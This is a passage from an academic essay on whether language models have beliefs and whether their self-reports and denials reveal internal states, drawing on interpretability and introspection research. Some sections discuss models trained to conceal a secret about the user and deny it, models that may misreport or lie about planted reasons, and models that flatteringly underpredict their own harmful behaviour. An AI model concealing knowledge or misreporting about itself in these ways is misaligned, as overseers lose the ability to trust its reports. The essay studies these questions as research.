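Interpretationism, made famous by Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also doesn't require beliefs to be hidden items inside the system, but it attributes beliefs and desires together. According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who applied it to ChatGPT in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the attributions must also be powerful and simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman start from the idea that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has any further goals the prompt gives it.

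Interpreters attribute beliefs and desires together, so they can sometimes explain a denial by adding a desire. The best interpretation of the gender model may be that it believes the user is a woman and wants to conceal this. In the case of Haiku's addition, we can already predict both its sums and its explanation by assuming that it can add and believes it carried the 1. Attributing a wish to conceal its real method would not help us predict anything new, and no one has shown that attributing a true belief about that method would either. An interpreter would have a reason to attribute this hidden belief only if Haiku did something else that depended on it, such as warning a user about the kind of mistake its real method tends to produce.

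Some people will accept that this is useful but still deny that a chatbot really believes anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers them the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but using Chalmers's term doesn't commit anyone to the view that this is all there is to belief. We can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder without first deciding whether it has a mind.

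But interpretation works only if the behaviour is stable enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this as the crucial question for interpretationism and consider the evidence suggestive but not decisive. Researchers have found that language models make different choices when the same problem is reworded, act against their stated confidence, and give probabilities that break the rules of probability. If a model's answer depends mostly on the wording, its answers do not express a belief.

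Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough for belief, and that experience with current models suggests they have one. People have beliefs even though they fall for framing effects and are bad at probability. But neither point establishes how consistent a given model is, or how much consistency a belief requires.

### Testing whether one belief explains many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) made this measurable in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked a model about the same case in many ways and checked whether a single number, which they interpret as its degree of belief, could account for all the answers. If it can, an observer should be able to work out the number from some of the answers and predict the rest.

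For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *z* is the inferred degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that something is true of the case, such as that a patient has kidney disease.
- *a* is the model's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) is the probability that the model decides yes, given *z*.
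- logit(*p*) is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when *p* is one half and negative when *p* is lower.
- α reflects how ready the model is to say yes to this prompt, and β how sharply its decision depends on *z*. Each prompt has its own α and β, which the researchers estimate from the model's answers on other cases.

When the prompt asks for a probability instead of a decision, they assume that the model's answers scatter around *z* itself. This fixes the scale of *z*, so a *z* of 0.3 corresponds to a stated probability of about 30%.

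Suppose the prompt tells the model to recommend screening if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%, and that α is 2.773 and β is 2. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the right-hand side of the formula is 0. That happens when logit(*z*) is −2.773/2, or −1.386, which makes *z* 0.2. So the model's threshold matches the 20% in its instructions.

If the model's other answers point to a *z* of 0.3 for a patient, logit(0.3) is −0.847 and the right-hand side is 2.773 − 1.694 = 1.079, so the model should recommend screening about 75% of the time. For a patient with a *z* of 0.1, it should recommend screening about 16% of the time. If β were 6 and the threshold stayed the same, these figures would be 96% and less than 1%. The larger β is, the closer the model comes to applying a strict cut-off.

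The formula is deliberately rigid, because a flexible enough one could encode any behaviour in a single number, and a good fit would then prove nothing. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They also assume that once *z* is known, one answer gives no further information about another.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In one, the model used details such as a patient's age, weight and medical history to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

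Each domain had 500 cases, and the model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the thing was, to be answered as a number, on a five-point scale, or as one of five ranges. The other thirteen asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve presented each of four thresholds in three ways. For example, a 20% threshold could be presented as an instruction to say yes at a probability of 20% or more, a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that wins four points or loses one. A perfectly consistent agent that cares only about the average result would switch from no to yes at the same *z* in all three.

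Smolin and Wilder then predicted the decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions, on cases they had not used to fit the formula. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower on both measures, and their decisions depended only loosely on *z*.

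A stricter test used a version of the formula that all three presentations share:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold the instructions imply, such as 0.2. The researchers could now fit the formula to two presentations and predict the third, fit it to two domains and predict the third, or do both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate, accounting for roughly 60–80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models got considerably worse. Someone who had watched a strong model screen patients and judge experiments could therefore predict how it would bet on werewolves.

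The objection from instability is therefore partly right about the weaker models. They often needed a higher *z* to say yes when the decision was a bet, whereas such effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model. But even the weaker models' answers varied systematically with *z*. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so turning them into numbers or decisions distorts them.

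### How often words and behaviour agree

In the result most relevant to disavowal, the researchers compared predictions based on all of a model's other answers with predictions based only on the probability it stated. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance (measured by how far the concordance index exceeded chance). It was much less predictive in weak models. So asking a capable model what it thinks predicts what it will do in tasks like these nearly as well as watching it make a dozen decisions.

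Another result counts against the idea that models have separate sets of beliefs for talking and deciding, at least in these tasks. Smolin and Wilder gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model's reports came from one set of beliefs and its decisions from another, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference. The decisions of capable models also contained little information about the truth beyond what *z* captured. They might have contained more if the models had been acting on knowledge they never reported.

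A model that says one thing and does another therefore looks like an exception, and anyone who claims to have found one should explain what is special about it. For the gender model, the explanation is its training. But agreement is easier in these tasks than in the batter's, because the questions are all about the world, not about how the model reached its judgment, so a model could score perfectly and still be wrong every time about its own method.

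The "behaviour" is also unusually close to talk, because every prompt, including those that ask for a decision, tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A model deciding whether to screen a patient may first write that the risk seems to be about 15% and then apply the threshold to that figure. Its decisions would then match its stated probabilities even if only the written reasoning connected them. By contrast, Haiku gave its sum without writing any steps, and a batter has only a fraction of a second to react. Repeating the experiment with immediate answers would better test whether an unspoken belief guides decisions.

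Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist can't do both if the predictions are good enough. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) focus on research into models' internals, but even they want that research to be grounded in behaviour. A *z* inferred from answers gives researchers something definite to look for inside the model.

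### Who holds the belief

So far "the model" has meant whatever holds the beliefs, but that could be any of several things. Millions of people may be talking to one set of weights at once, and the answers in one conversation can contradict those in another. If the two conflicting beliefs belong to different holders, neither holder is inconsistent, just as two people who disagree need not be.

Beckmann and Butlin compare the main options:

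| Holder of the belief | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The network and its weights, wherever they run | Its behaviour varies enormously between conversations |
| A physical instance | A particular piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
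| A thread | One conversation, even if a different model takes over | The new model replaces all the internal states of the old one |
| A persona in one conversation | The part of a conversation in which the model keeps to one character | It starts out with access to an earlier character's memories |
| A persona across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character, wherever it appears | No memory connects its appearances |

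Chalmers favours threads, and Goldstein and Lederman also reject the model as the believer. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because, as a conversation continues, the model stores information at each token that it can draw on later. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, features for the word "rabbit" become active before it starts the second line, and steer the line towards that ending. A different model that took over halfway would receive only the text, so it would have to build its own internal states from the beginning and might choose another rhyme.

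The last two options in the table rely on personas, which Beckmann and Butlin define as stable characters, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, that a model can return to. The helpful assistant is one. Another, which they call Aura after a name Chalmers suggested, says it is conscious and tends to appear after long conversations about the model's inner life. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen3 32B such a conversation and then asked "who are you?" ten times. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they shifted the information stored from its earlier turns towards the assistant persona, it always called itself a language model instead.

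This evidence comes from one model and one conversation, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on internal states that carry over from earlier in the conversation. It is less clear whether a persona has beliefs of its own, since experiments on role-play suggest that a model can play a part convincingly without changing what it represents as true.

Distinguishing these holders of belief removes some contradictions. Suppose one user persuades Aura that a certain event happened last week, and another user persuades Aura in a separate conversation that it did not. If each conversation is a separate believer, each is consistent, but if Aura is one mind across all its conversations, it believes both that the event happened and that it didn't. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this very troubling, because Aura has had different experiences in the two conversations, much as one person has at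 different times.

It helps much less with disavowal. Haiku gave the sum and the false explanation in the same conversation, as the same helpful assistant, so on every option in the table a single holder did both. Neither an "adder" persona that produced the sum nor an "explainer" persona that produced the explanation would be a stable character with values and traits, and such personas would be as easy to invent as the extra fragments that worried Egan. The gender model learned its secret through training, which changed the weights, so both the secret and the habit of denying it are available in every conversation.

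Experiments can partly determine how much belief belongs to the weights and how much to a conversation. Smolin and Wilder investigated this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. They had each model reason about a case five separate times, without asking it to settle on a number. They then started five new branches from the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each branch. This gave 25 answers per case, in five groups of five, with the answers in each group following the same piece of reasoning.

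About half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came first, whereas none would have if only the weights mattered. In a follow-up with all 16 prompts, the researchers predicted some of a model's answers from others that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions from different reasoning were usually better than chance, so separate conversations with one model tend to share beliefs. Predictions from the same reasoning were generally more accurate, sometimes by a lot.

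A model that denies something in one conversation and relies on it in another may have reasoned its way to different beliefs in the two. This could easily explain an occasional denial, but not one that the model repeats in every conversation. To rule it out, researchers could let a model reason once, copy the conversation at that point, and ask for a decision in one copy and for the model's opinion in the other.

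## Does the model's denial tell us anything about its own states?

Brownstein and Michaelson's argument relies on the premise that a sincere denial is some evidence that the speaker doesn't believe what he denies. For a language model, that depends on whether it would have answered differently had its internal state been different. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of the state after a denial = odds before × P(denial | state) / P(denial | no state)

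If a model denies a state equally often whether or not it has that state, the fraction is 1 and the denial leaves the odds unchanged. Defenders of the first view could then ignore the denial, and defenders of the second would lose what looked like their most direct evidence. On the third view, the denial would still count because what a model says is part of the pattern that makes up belief, but it would not be evidence about the rest of the pattern.

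A denial can arise in at least four ways. A model may check its own states and miss the relevant one. It may repeat how people explain such things, as Claude 3.5 Haiku probably does when it says that it carried the 1 when adding. Developers may have trained it to give a stock answer, much as people say "fine, thanks" without considering their health. Or it may have the information and lie about it. A copied explanation or a stock answer would be the same whatever state the model was in.

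### Asking about grammar and measuring it

Privileged access is the ability to report on one's own states better than a well-informed outsider could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by her expression or what she says. A correct report doesn't prove that a model has this access. In one case the paper describes, a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Later work showed that its answer followed the style of the text it had just written, not the setting, so anyone reading the text could have made the same guess.

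Grammar allows a stricter test because researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can also ask the model which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* and found that they often gave different results. The probabilities were generally at least as accurate as the answers. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

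Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models' answers about grammar draw on the probabilities they give to sentences. They gave 21 open models, the largest with 405 billion weights, 1,048 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They recorded which sentence in each pair the model gave the higher probability, and which it chose when asked something like "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The models did well by both methods, so they understood the question, but the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25.

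Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that each method picks the grammatical sentence 80% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that they agree on 76% of pairs. That sounds high, but nearly all of it comes from both methods usually being right.

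Weak agreement doesn't rule out privileged access, since a model's access to its own probabilities might be poor but still better than anyone else's. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. If Llama's answers fit Llama's probabilities better than they fit Qwen's, Llama may be introspecting, or it may have learned its grammar from the same text that shaped its probabilities. A near-identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting weights, is a better comparison because it shares that learning but not the first model's internal states. If the first model's answers fit both sets of probabilities equally well, we don't need introspection to explain the fit.

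They found this on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for the test to be useful. A model's answers did not fit its own probabilities significantly better than they fit the probabilities of near-identical models or other members of its family. The fit was worse only with unrelated models, where the correlation was 0.03 lower. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there is no right answer for a model's answers and probabilities to converge on.

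The control has a weakness, because the more alike two models are, the less information one can have that the other lacks. The near-identical models' probabilities were too similar to a model's own to distinguish reliably. The result is more convincing because it also held across all pairs of models once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar each pair was. They accept that larger closed models might behave differently.

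An English speaker's judgment that "look up it" sounds wrong comes partly from the rule she follows when she speaks. But when one of these models calls a sentence ungrammatical, we can't assume that the answer comes from whatever guides its own writing, so its denial is weak evidence about what it has learned.

### Later tests of self-knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a different kind of self-knowledge. They measured how often each model showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the model to predict its own rates in different situations. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Given only a description of the situation, the models averaged 0.04.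 Given the exact test questions, they reached 0.24, but they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general". A model's predictions about itself also fit other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

The strongest models were no better at this than the small ones, though the margin of error does not rule out a modest improvement. The one clear effect of naming the model in the question was to make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of dangerous behaviour, they uniformly denied it when asked about themselves or any other named model, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general.

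Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have nothing to introspect on when it reports how often it gives in to users. That rate, taken across thousands of conversations, is a fact about its weights, and no single run of the model represents it. Haiku's addition is a better candidate for introspection, because the features that do the adding are active in the same conversation where Haiku explains its method.

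Other studies do find an advantage for self-reports. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites this alongside Song and colleagues' result and calls the evidence mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. But those other models all came from different families, so the study lacks the control that decided the result in the grammar study, and the advantage could come from similarity alone.

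### Models that answer "no" by default

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting a state into a model and asking the model about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The best Claude model detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how this works, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers obtained a direction for "bread", for example, by subtracting the model's average activation for 100 unrelated words from its activation on "Tell me about bread". They told the model that they might inject a "thought", steered it with the direction, and asked whether it detected one. Across 500 concepts, it detected the injection 38% of the time on average, ranging from every time for garlic to never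 for silk. It never reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

An injected thought sometimes seems to influence what the model writes even as the model denies detecting it. When the injected thought was "mirrors", the model said that it detected no injected thought, then remarked that it had been considering "the inherent limitations of self-perception".

The paper traces these denials to a group of "gate" features that push the model towards "no" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. An injected concept activates many other features, each of which weakly suppresses the gates, and if the gates are suppressed enough, the model can say "yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they also began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it still named the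 concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% without the change to the gates, so most of the information was still available to a model that would usually have denied noticing anything.

Some of the denial comes from training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and refusals depend largely on one direction in the activations. Removing this direction raised detection of a weaker injection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

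By these figures, the model's original denials were very weak evidence that no injection had occurred. If half of all trials include an injection, and every answer that doesn't report one counts as a denial, then a denial before the change lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 47%. This is because the model gives a denial in 89.2% of trials with an injection and in all trials without one. After the change, a denial lowers the probability to 28%. A "yes" was very strong evidence even before the change, so a model's denials can be almost uninformative even when its reports of having a state are believable.

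The researchers also trained five models to prefer answers that affirm having inner states over answers that deny it, using about a thousand pairs of answers. In one version, the preferred answers said that the model doesn't feel things as humans do but has something that plays the same role. This version raised correct detection in all five models and kept false alarms near zero. A version with bolder claims about inner states worked in four of the five. Training the models to sound emotional produced many false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to come from the models no longer denying inner states rather than from a more introspective style.

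A sceptic can say that steering just makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, a problem that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises for tests of this kind. The near absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because the model is steered only on trials where "yes" is correct. Two findings in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* are better evidence against it. The features that most directly promote "yes" had no effect on detection. Also, in 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts tested, steering in either direction along the difference between the two concepts triggered detection, which one shared push towards "yes" couldn't explain.

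It is less clear what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two, so their "yes" may mean only that they detected something unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect an injection and then make up the concept. But if a model detects something unusual and still answers "no", its denial is misleading, whether or not we call the detection introspection.

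In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images as well as text often failed to report an injected concept. Adding a direction associated with answering "yes" restored correct reports, so the concept had been available to the models. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour and could be read from its activations where the answer formed, and the model could learn to name it without error. Yet asking about the state produced more reports than matched controls did in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. Here too, the model's answers were almost no help in determining whether the state was present, although not reporting a state is different from denying it.

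These results all concern states that researchers forced on a model. They don't show that a model has similar access to a belief about its user, let alone to the method it uses to add two numbers.

### Denials in 115 models

Developers also influence how models talk about whether they have an inner life. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured this across 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model first chose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment and responded to it. It then described the quality of its thinking and rated it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". Another language model judged whether the answers denied having preferences or experience.

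Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first answers and 18.0% of final reflections. More than half of the conversations that began with a denial also had one in the reflection, compared with 10–16% of the others. Denial rates varied widely by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences in 82–95% of conversations at both points, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 did so in 5% of first answers and 85% of reflections.

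DeTure interprets this as "systematic trained misrepresentation" of the models' own states and argues that it could make models less honest about other things. The measurements don't establish either claim. A model misrepresents its states only if it has the states it denies, and DeTure acknowledges having no way to check this. DeTure also didn't observe the training or test whether models that deny more are less reliable elsewhere. A model that called the question uncertain could receive the same label as one that flatly said it had no preferences, although only the flat denial is a disavowal.

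The title refers to the idea that models trained to avoid the word "consciousness" still write about it in disguise. DeTure bases this on 100 prompts from models that had denied having preferences, in which a language model found recurring themes such as thresholds, archives and silence. But these themes are common in fiction. Models that denied having preferences also chose prompts about consciousness 31% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. DeTure thinks training suppressed the vocabulary but not the interest. A simpler reading is that these models write about consciousness less.

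The pattern of denials is more useful than DeTure's explanation of it. Qwen 3.5 and Llama describe their inner lives very differently, and this is much more likely to be because their developers trained them to talk differently than because their inner lives differ as much. GPT-5.1's two rates come from different questions, so they don't strictly conflict, but the large gap between them suggests that the form of the question matters a great deal. If training explains why Qwen says it has no preferences, it may equally explain why Llama, which rarely denies anything, goes along with the suggestion that it has some.

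### Training a model to explain itself

Training may be able to make a model's denials informative. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" added, and asked how its answer would change without the hint. The hint affected the answer about half the time. Before any special training, Qwen said that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, so its denials were close to worthless as evidence of whether the hint had affected it.

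Li and colleagues then trained Qwen on the true results of removing the hint. On new questions, its explanations were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same facts about Qwen. They conclude that Qwen benefits from privileged access to its own workings.

Their other results suggest that similarity explains part of the gap. They trained models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features and Qwen scored 70, but the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77. This matches what Song and colleagues found for grammar. The hint experiment included no close relative of Qwen, so it can't separate privileged access from similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used Qwen3-8B and a version of the same Llama to predict answers to a wider range of prompts, and found that each model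 predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own.

Training a model on records of its past behaviour may also change that behaviour, leaving the model with an accurate description of what it used to do. Blandfort and Pawar saw this happen in models trained on their own records. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to avoid it. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour and also penalised it for departing from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, but so did its explanations. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model gave the one that fit its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories, and 63% for whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty, its explanations fit the old behaviour better.

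In a harder test, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, with no explanations attached. The model then correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5% of its answers to these questions and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. A model with only the original explanation training predicted this model's answers no better than chance. The researchers also copied activations from one hint question into another. Copies that had a larger effect on the model's answer generally had a larger effect on its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53.

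So training can tie a model's explanations to what it currently does, and a denial from such a model deserves real weight. If the hint had mattered, the model probably wouldn't have said that removing it would make no difference. But each model in the study learned to explain only one kind of influence, and it could have done so by working out what it would answer without the hint, which doesn't require knowing how it arrives at any answer. Singh and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments on self-prediction. A model could learn to report reliably that a hint had changed its answer and still say, wrongly, that it adds numbers by carrying the 1.

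### What a denial is worth

A model's denial is stronger evidence that a state is absent if the model usually detects such states when they are present. Gemma's original denials lowered the probability of an injected concept by three percentage points, and a better introspector's would lower it much more. Denials also bear on whether a state counts as a belief. Someone who follows Stich in treating access as a mark of belief can take a model's failure to find a state as a sign that the state is subdoxastic, however strongly it drives behaviour. But removing Gemma's refusal direction made many of the missing reports appear, which looks more like the blocked access that Stich was willing to allow for beliefs.

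An explanation that a model copied from human writing is not evidence against a hidden state. If Haiku learned its account of addition from human writing, it would describe carrying the 1 whether it carried, estimated or looked up the whole answer in a table. A stock answer that training has attached to a kind of question isn't evidence against a hidden state either. Cywiński and colleagues' model was trained to deny knowing the user's gender, so its denial shows only that the training worked. Researchers can test for a stock answer by undoing the training that produced it and checking whether the denials begin to vary with the state.

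If a model's denial is a lie, it is evidence that the model holds the belief, because lying requires believing that what you say is false. But it is hard to show that a model is lying. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that asks only how many statements on a list are true, which hides the answer about any single statement. They found no hidden knowledge in cases where direct questions had found none, but couldn't rule out strategic misreporting. It is stronger evidence of lying when a model reports a harmless state but conceals an embarrassing one of the same kind. The larger Qwen3 model did this with the reasons that Hao and colleagues planted.

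The batter's denial, like Haiku's, is poor evidence about what it describes, because he learned his account from coaches and would probably give it whatever his eyes did. But Brownstein and Michaelson use it as evidence of what he *believes* about his eyes, and it is quite good evidence of that. He has no reason to mislead anyone, he would teach a child to bat the same way, and footage of his own eyes would surprise him. We can't assume that a language model believes what it says, because its training could have produced the same words without any such belief.

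The argument from disavowal is therefore much weaker for Haiku than for the batter. This removes an objection to the claim that Haiku has a hidden belief about how it adds, but gives no reason to think the claim is true. An intellectualist still needs evidence other than Haiku's reports.

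## Is there an internal state with the right content that causes the behaviour?

Since a model's own reports can't settle whether it has a hidden belief, an intellectualist has to find a state inside the model whose content is the disavowed proposition, and show that this state helps produce the behaviour. Researchers are now good at reading information from activations, but showing that the model uses that information is much harder.

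### Information that a model has but may not use

The early activations preserve nearly the whole prompt, so a powerful enough probe could compute from them almost anything that follows from the prompt, even if the model never computes it. Researchers therefore usually prefer linear probes, which only multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results. Such a probe can compute little itself, so if it succeeds, the information must already be fairly explicit in the activations, though the model may not use it.

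*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six states, including how expert the model's audience is. A probe could read the audience's expertise from the model's activations, but steering along the probe's direction did not change what the model wrote. The paper concludes that the model encodes this state without acting on it.

That may be too quick, because the direction that reads a piece of information best can be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers, and both were on average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones. Among statements of either kind, the first number varies little (a variance of 1) and the second varies a lot (a variance of 9). A good probe should rely mostly on the first number, because the second is noisy. If the two vary independently, the best weights are the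 differences divided by the variances, 1 and 1/9. But to turn a typical false statement's activation into a typical true one's, we would have to raise both numbers by 1. In general,

best probe direction ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two average activations and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. The natural direction for steering is Δμ itself.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in three open models. They scaled each direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and for whether a review was positive, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the information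 the probe detects, and the experiment may have steered in the wrong direction.

If pushing on an internal state changes the behaviour, the push may have created a dependence that wasn't there before, as a successful edit to a stored fact may. Switching the state off is therefore usually a better test of whether the behaviour depends on it.

### Four criteria for a belief

Researchers can't infer a model's beliefs by offering it bets for money, and until recently they had little other behaviour to study. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

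| Criterion | What it requires | A state that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its readings are mostly right about facts the model ought to know | One that tracks what is true in some fictional world |
| Coherence | Its readings fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded | One that marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true |
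| Uniformity | One way of reading it works for every subject | One that marks truth about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on it, as people rely on beliefs, to produce its output | The state for audience expertise, if the model really does nothing with it |

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their criteria, even though people have false beliefs, because true beliefs should help to explain why a model does so well, and because researchers have to start with sentences whose truth they know. Once they can read true beliefs reliably, they can look for false ones.

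Testing an internal state on settled facts can't show whether it tracks truth or something that usually accompanies truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, easy to check online and accepted by most people in the West. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass on accuracy and be fairly coherent too. A state that tracks a fictional world is perfectly coherent but fails on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want a candidate state to do well on several criteria at once.

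The uniformity criterion is partly for the researchers' convenience. If a model tracked truth differently for cities and numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would say it had beliefs in some sense but no single state for them. Anyone who thinks beliefs are fragmented has reason to resist this criterion, because separate stores of belief might well mark truth in different ways.

The most important question here is whether the model uses the state. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it recommends the newspaper. That would be good evidence that the model had relied on the state they changed. Most cases are less clear, because a belief's effect on behaviour also depends on the model's goals. For example,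 true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to deceive people or to inform them.

### What truth probes read

The first truth probes did badly by these standards. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that accurately distinguished true statements from false ones, but none of the statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. It fell this far even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes may have been detecting something closer to whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do with or without a "not".

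Burns and colleagues had relied on coherence instead. Their method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite readings, without any information about which is true. It also broke down on rephrased and negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this happened because many things besides belief have this structure.

Later probes were better. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark used the difference between average activations on true and false statements as a probe. This probe did worse than an ordinary trained probe on a model with 7 billion weights, but about as well on models with 13 and 70 billion. But they also found that the direction for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity.

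In another experiment, a probe on the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B classified clear truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy. In later layers, the information was either gone or no longer readable by a linear probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) infers that a model that gives a false answer has sometimes already determined the truth. That would be close to what the first view requires, which is a state with the content *p* in a model that outputs not-*p*. But if later layers lose the information, they may never have used it.

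Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) noted in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes tend to be more accurate than the models' answers. They argued that the two can disagree for reasons other than lying, which is how researchers have been tempted to explain such mismatches. For example, researchers usually train a probe on the right answers, so it can learn to pick out signals that have little influence on the model's answers.

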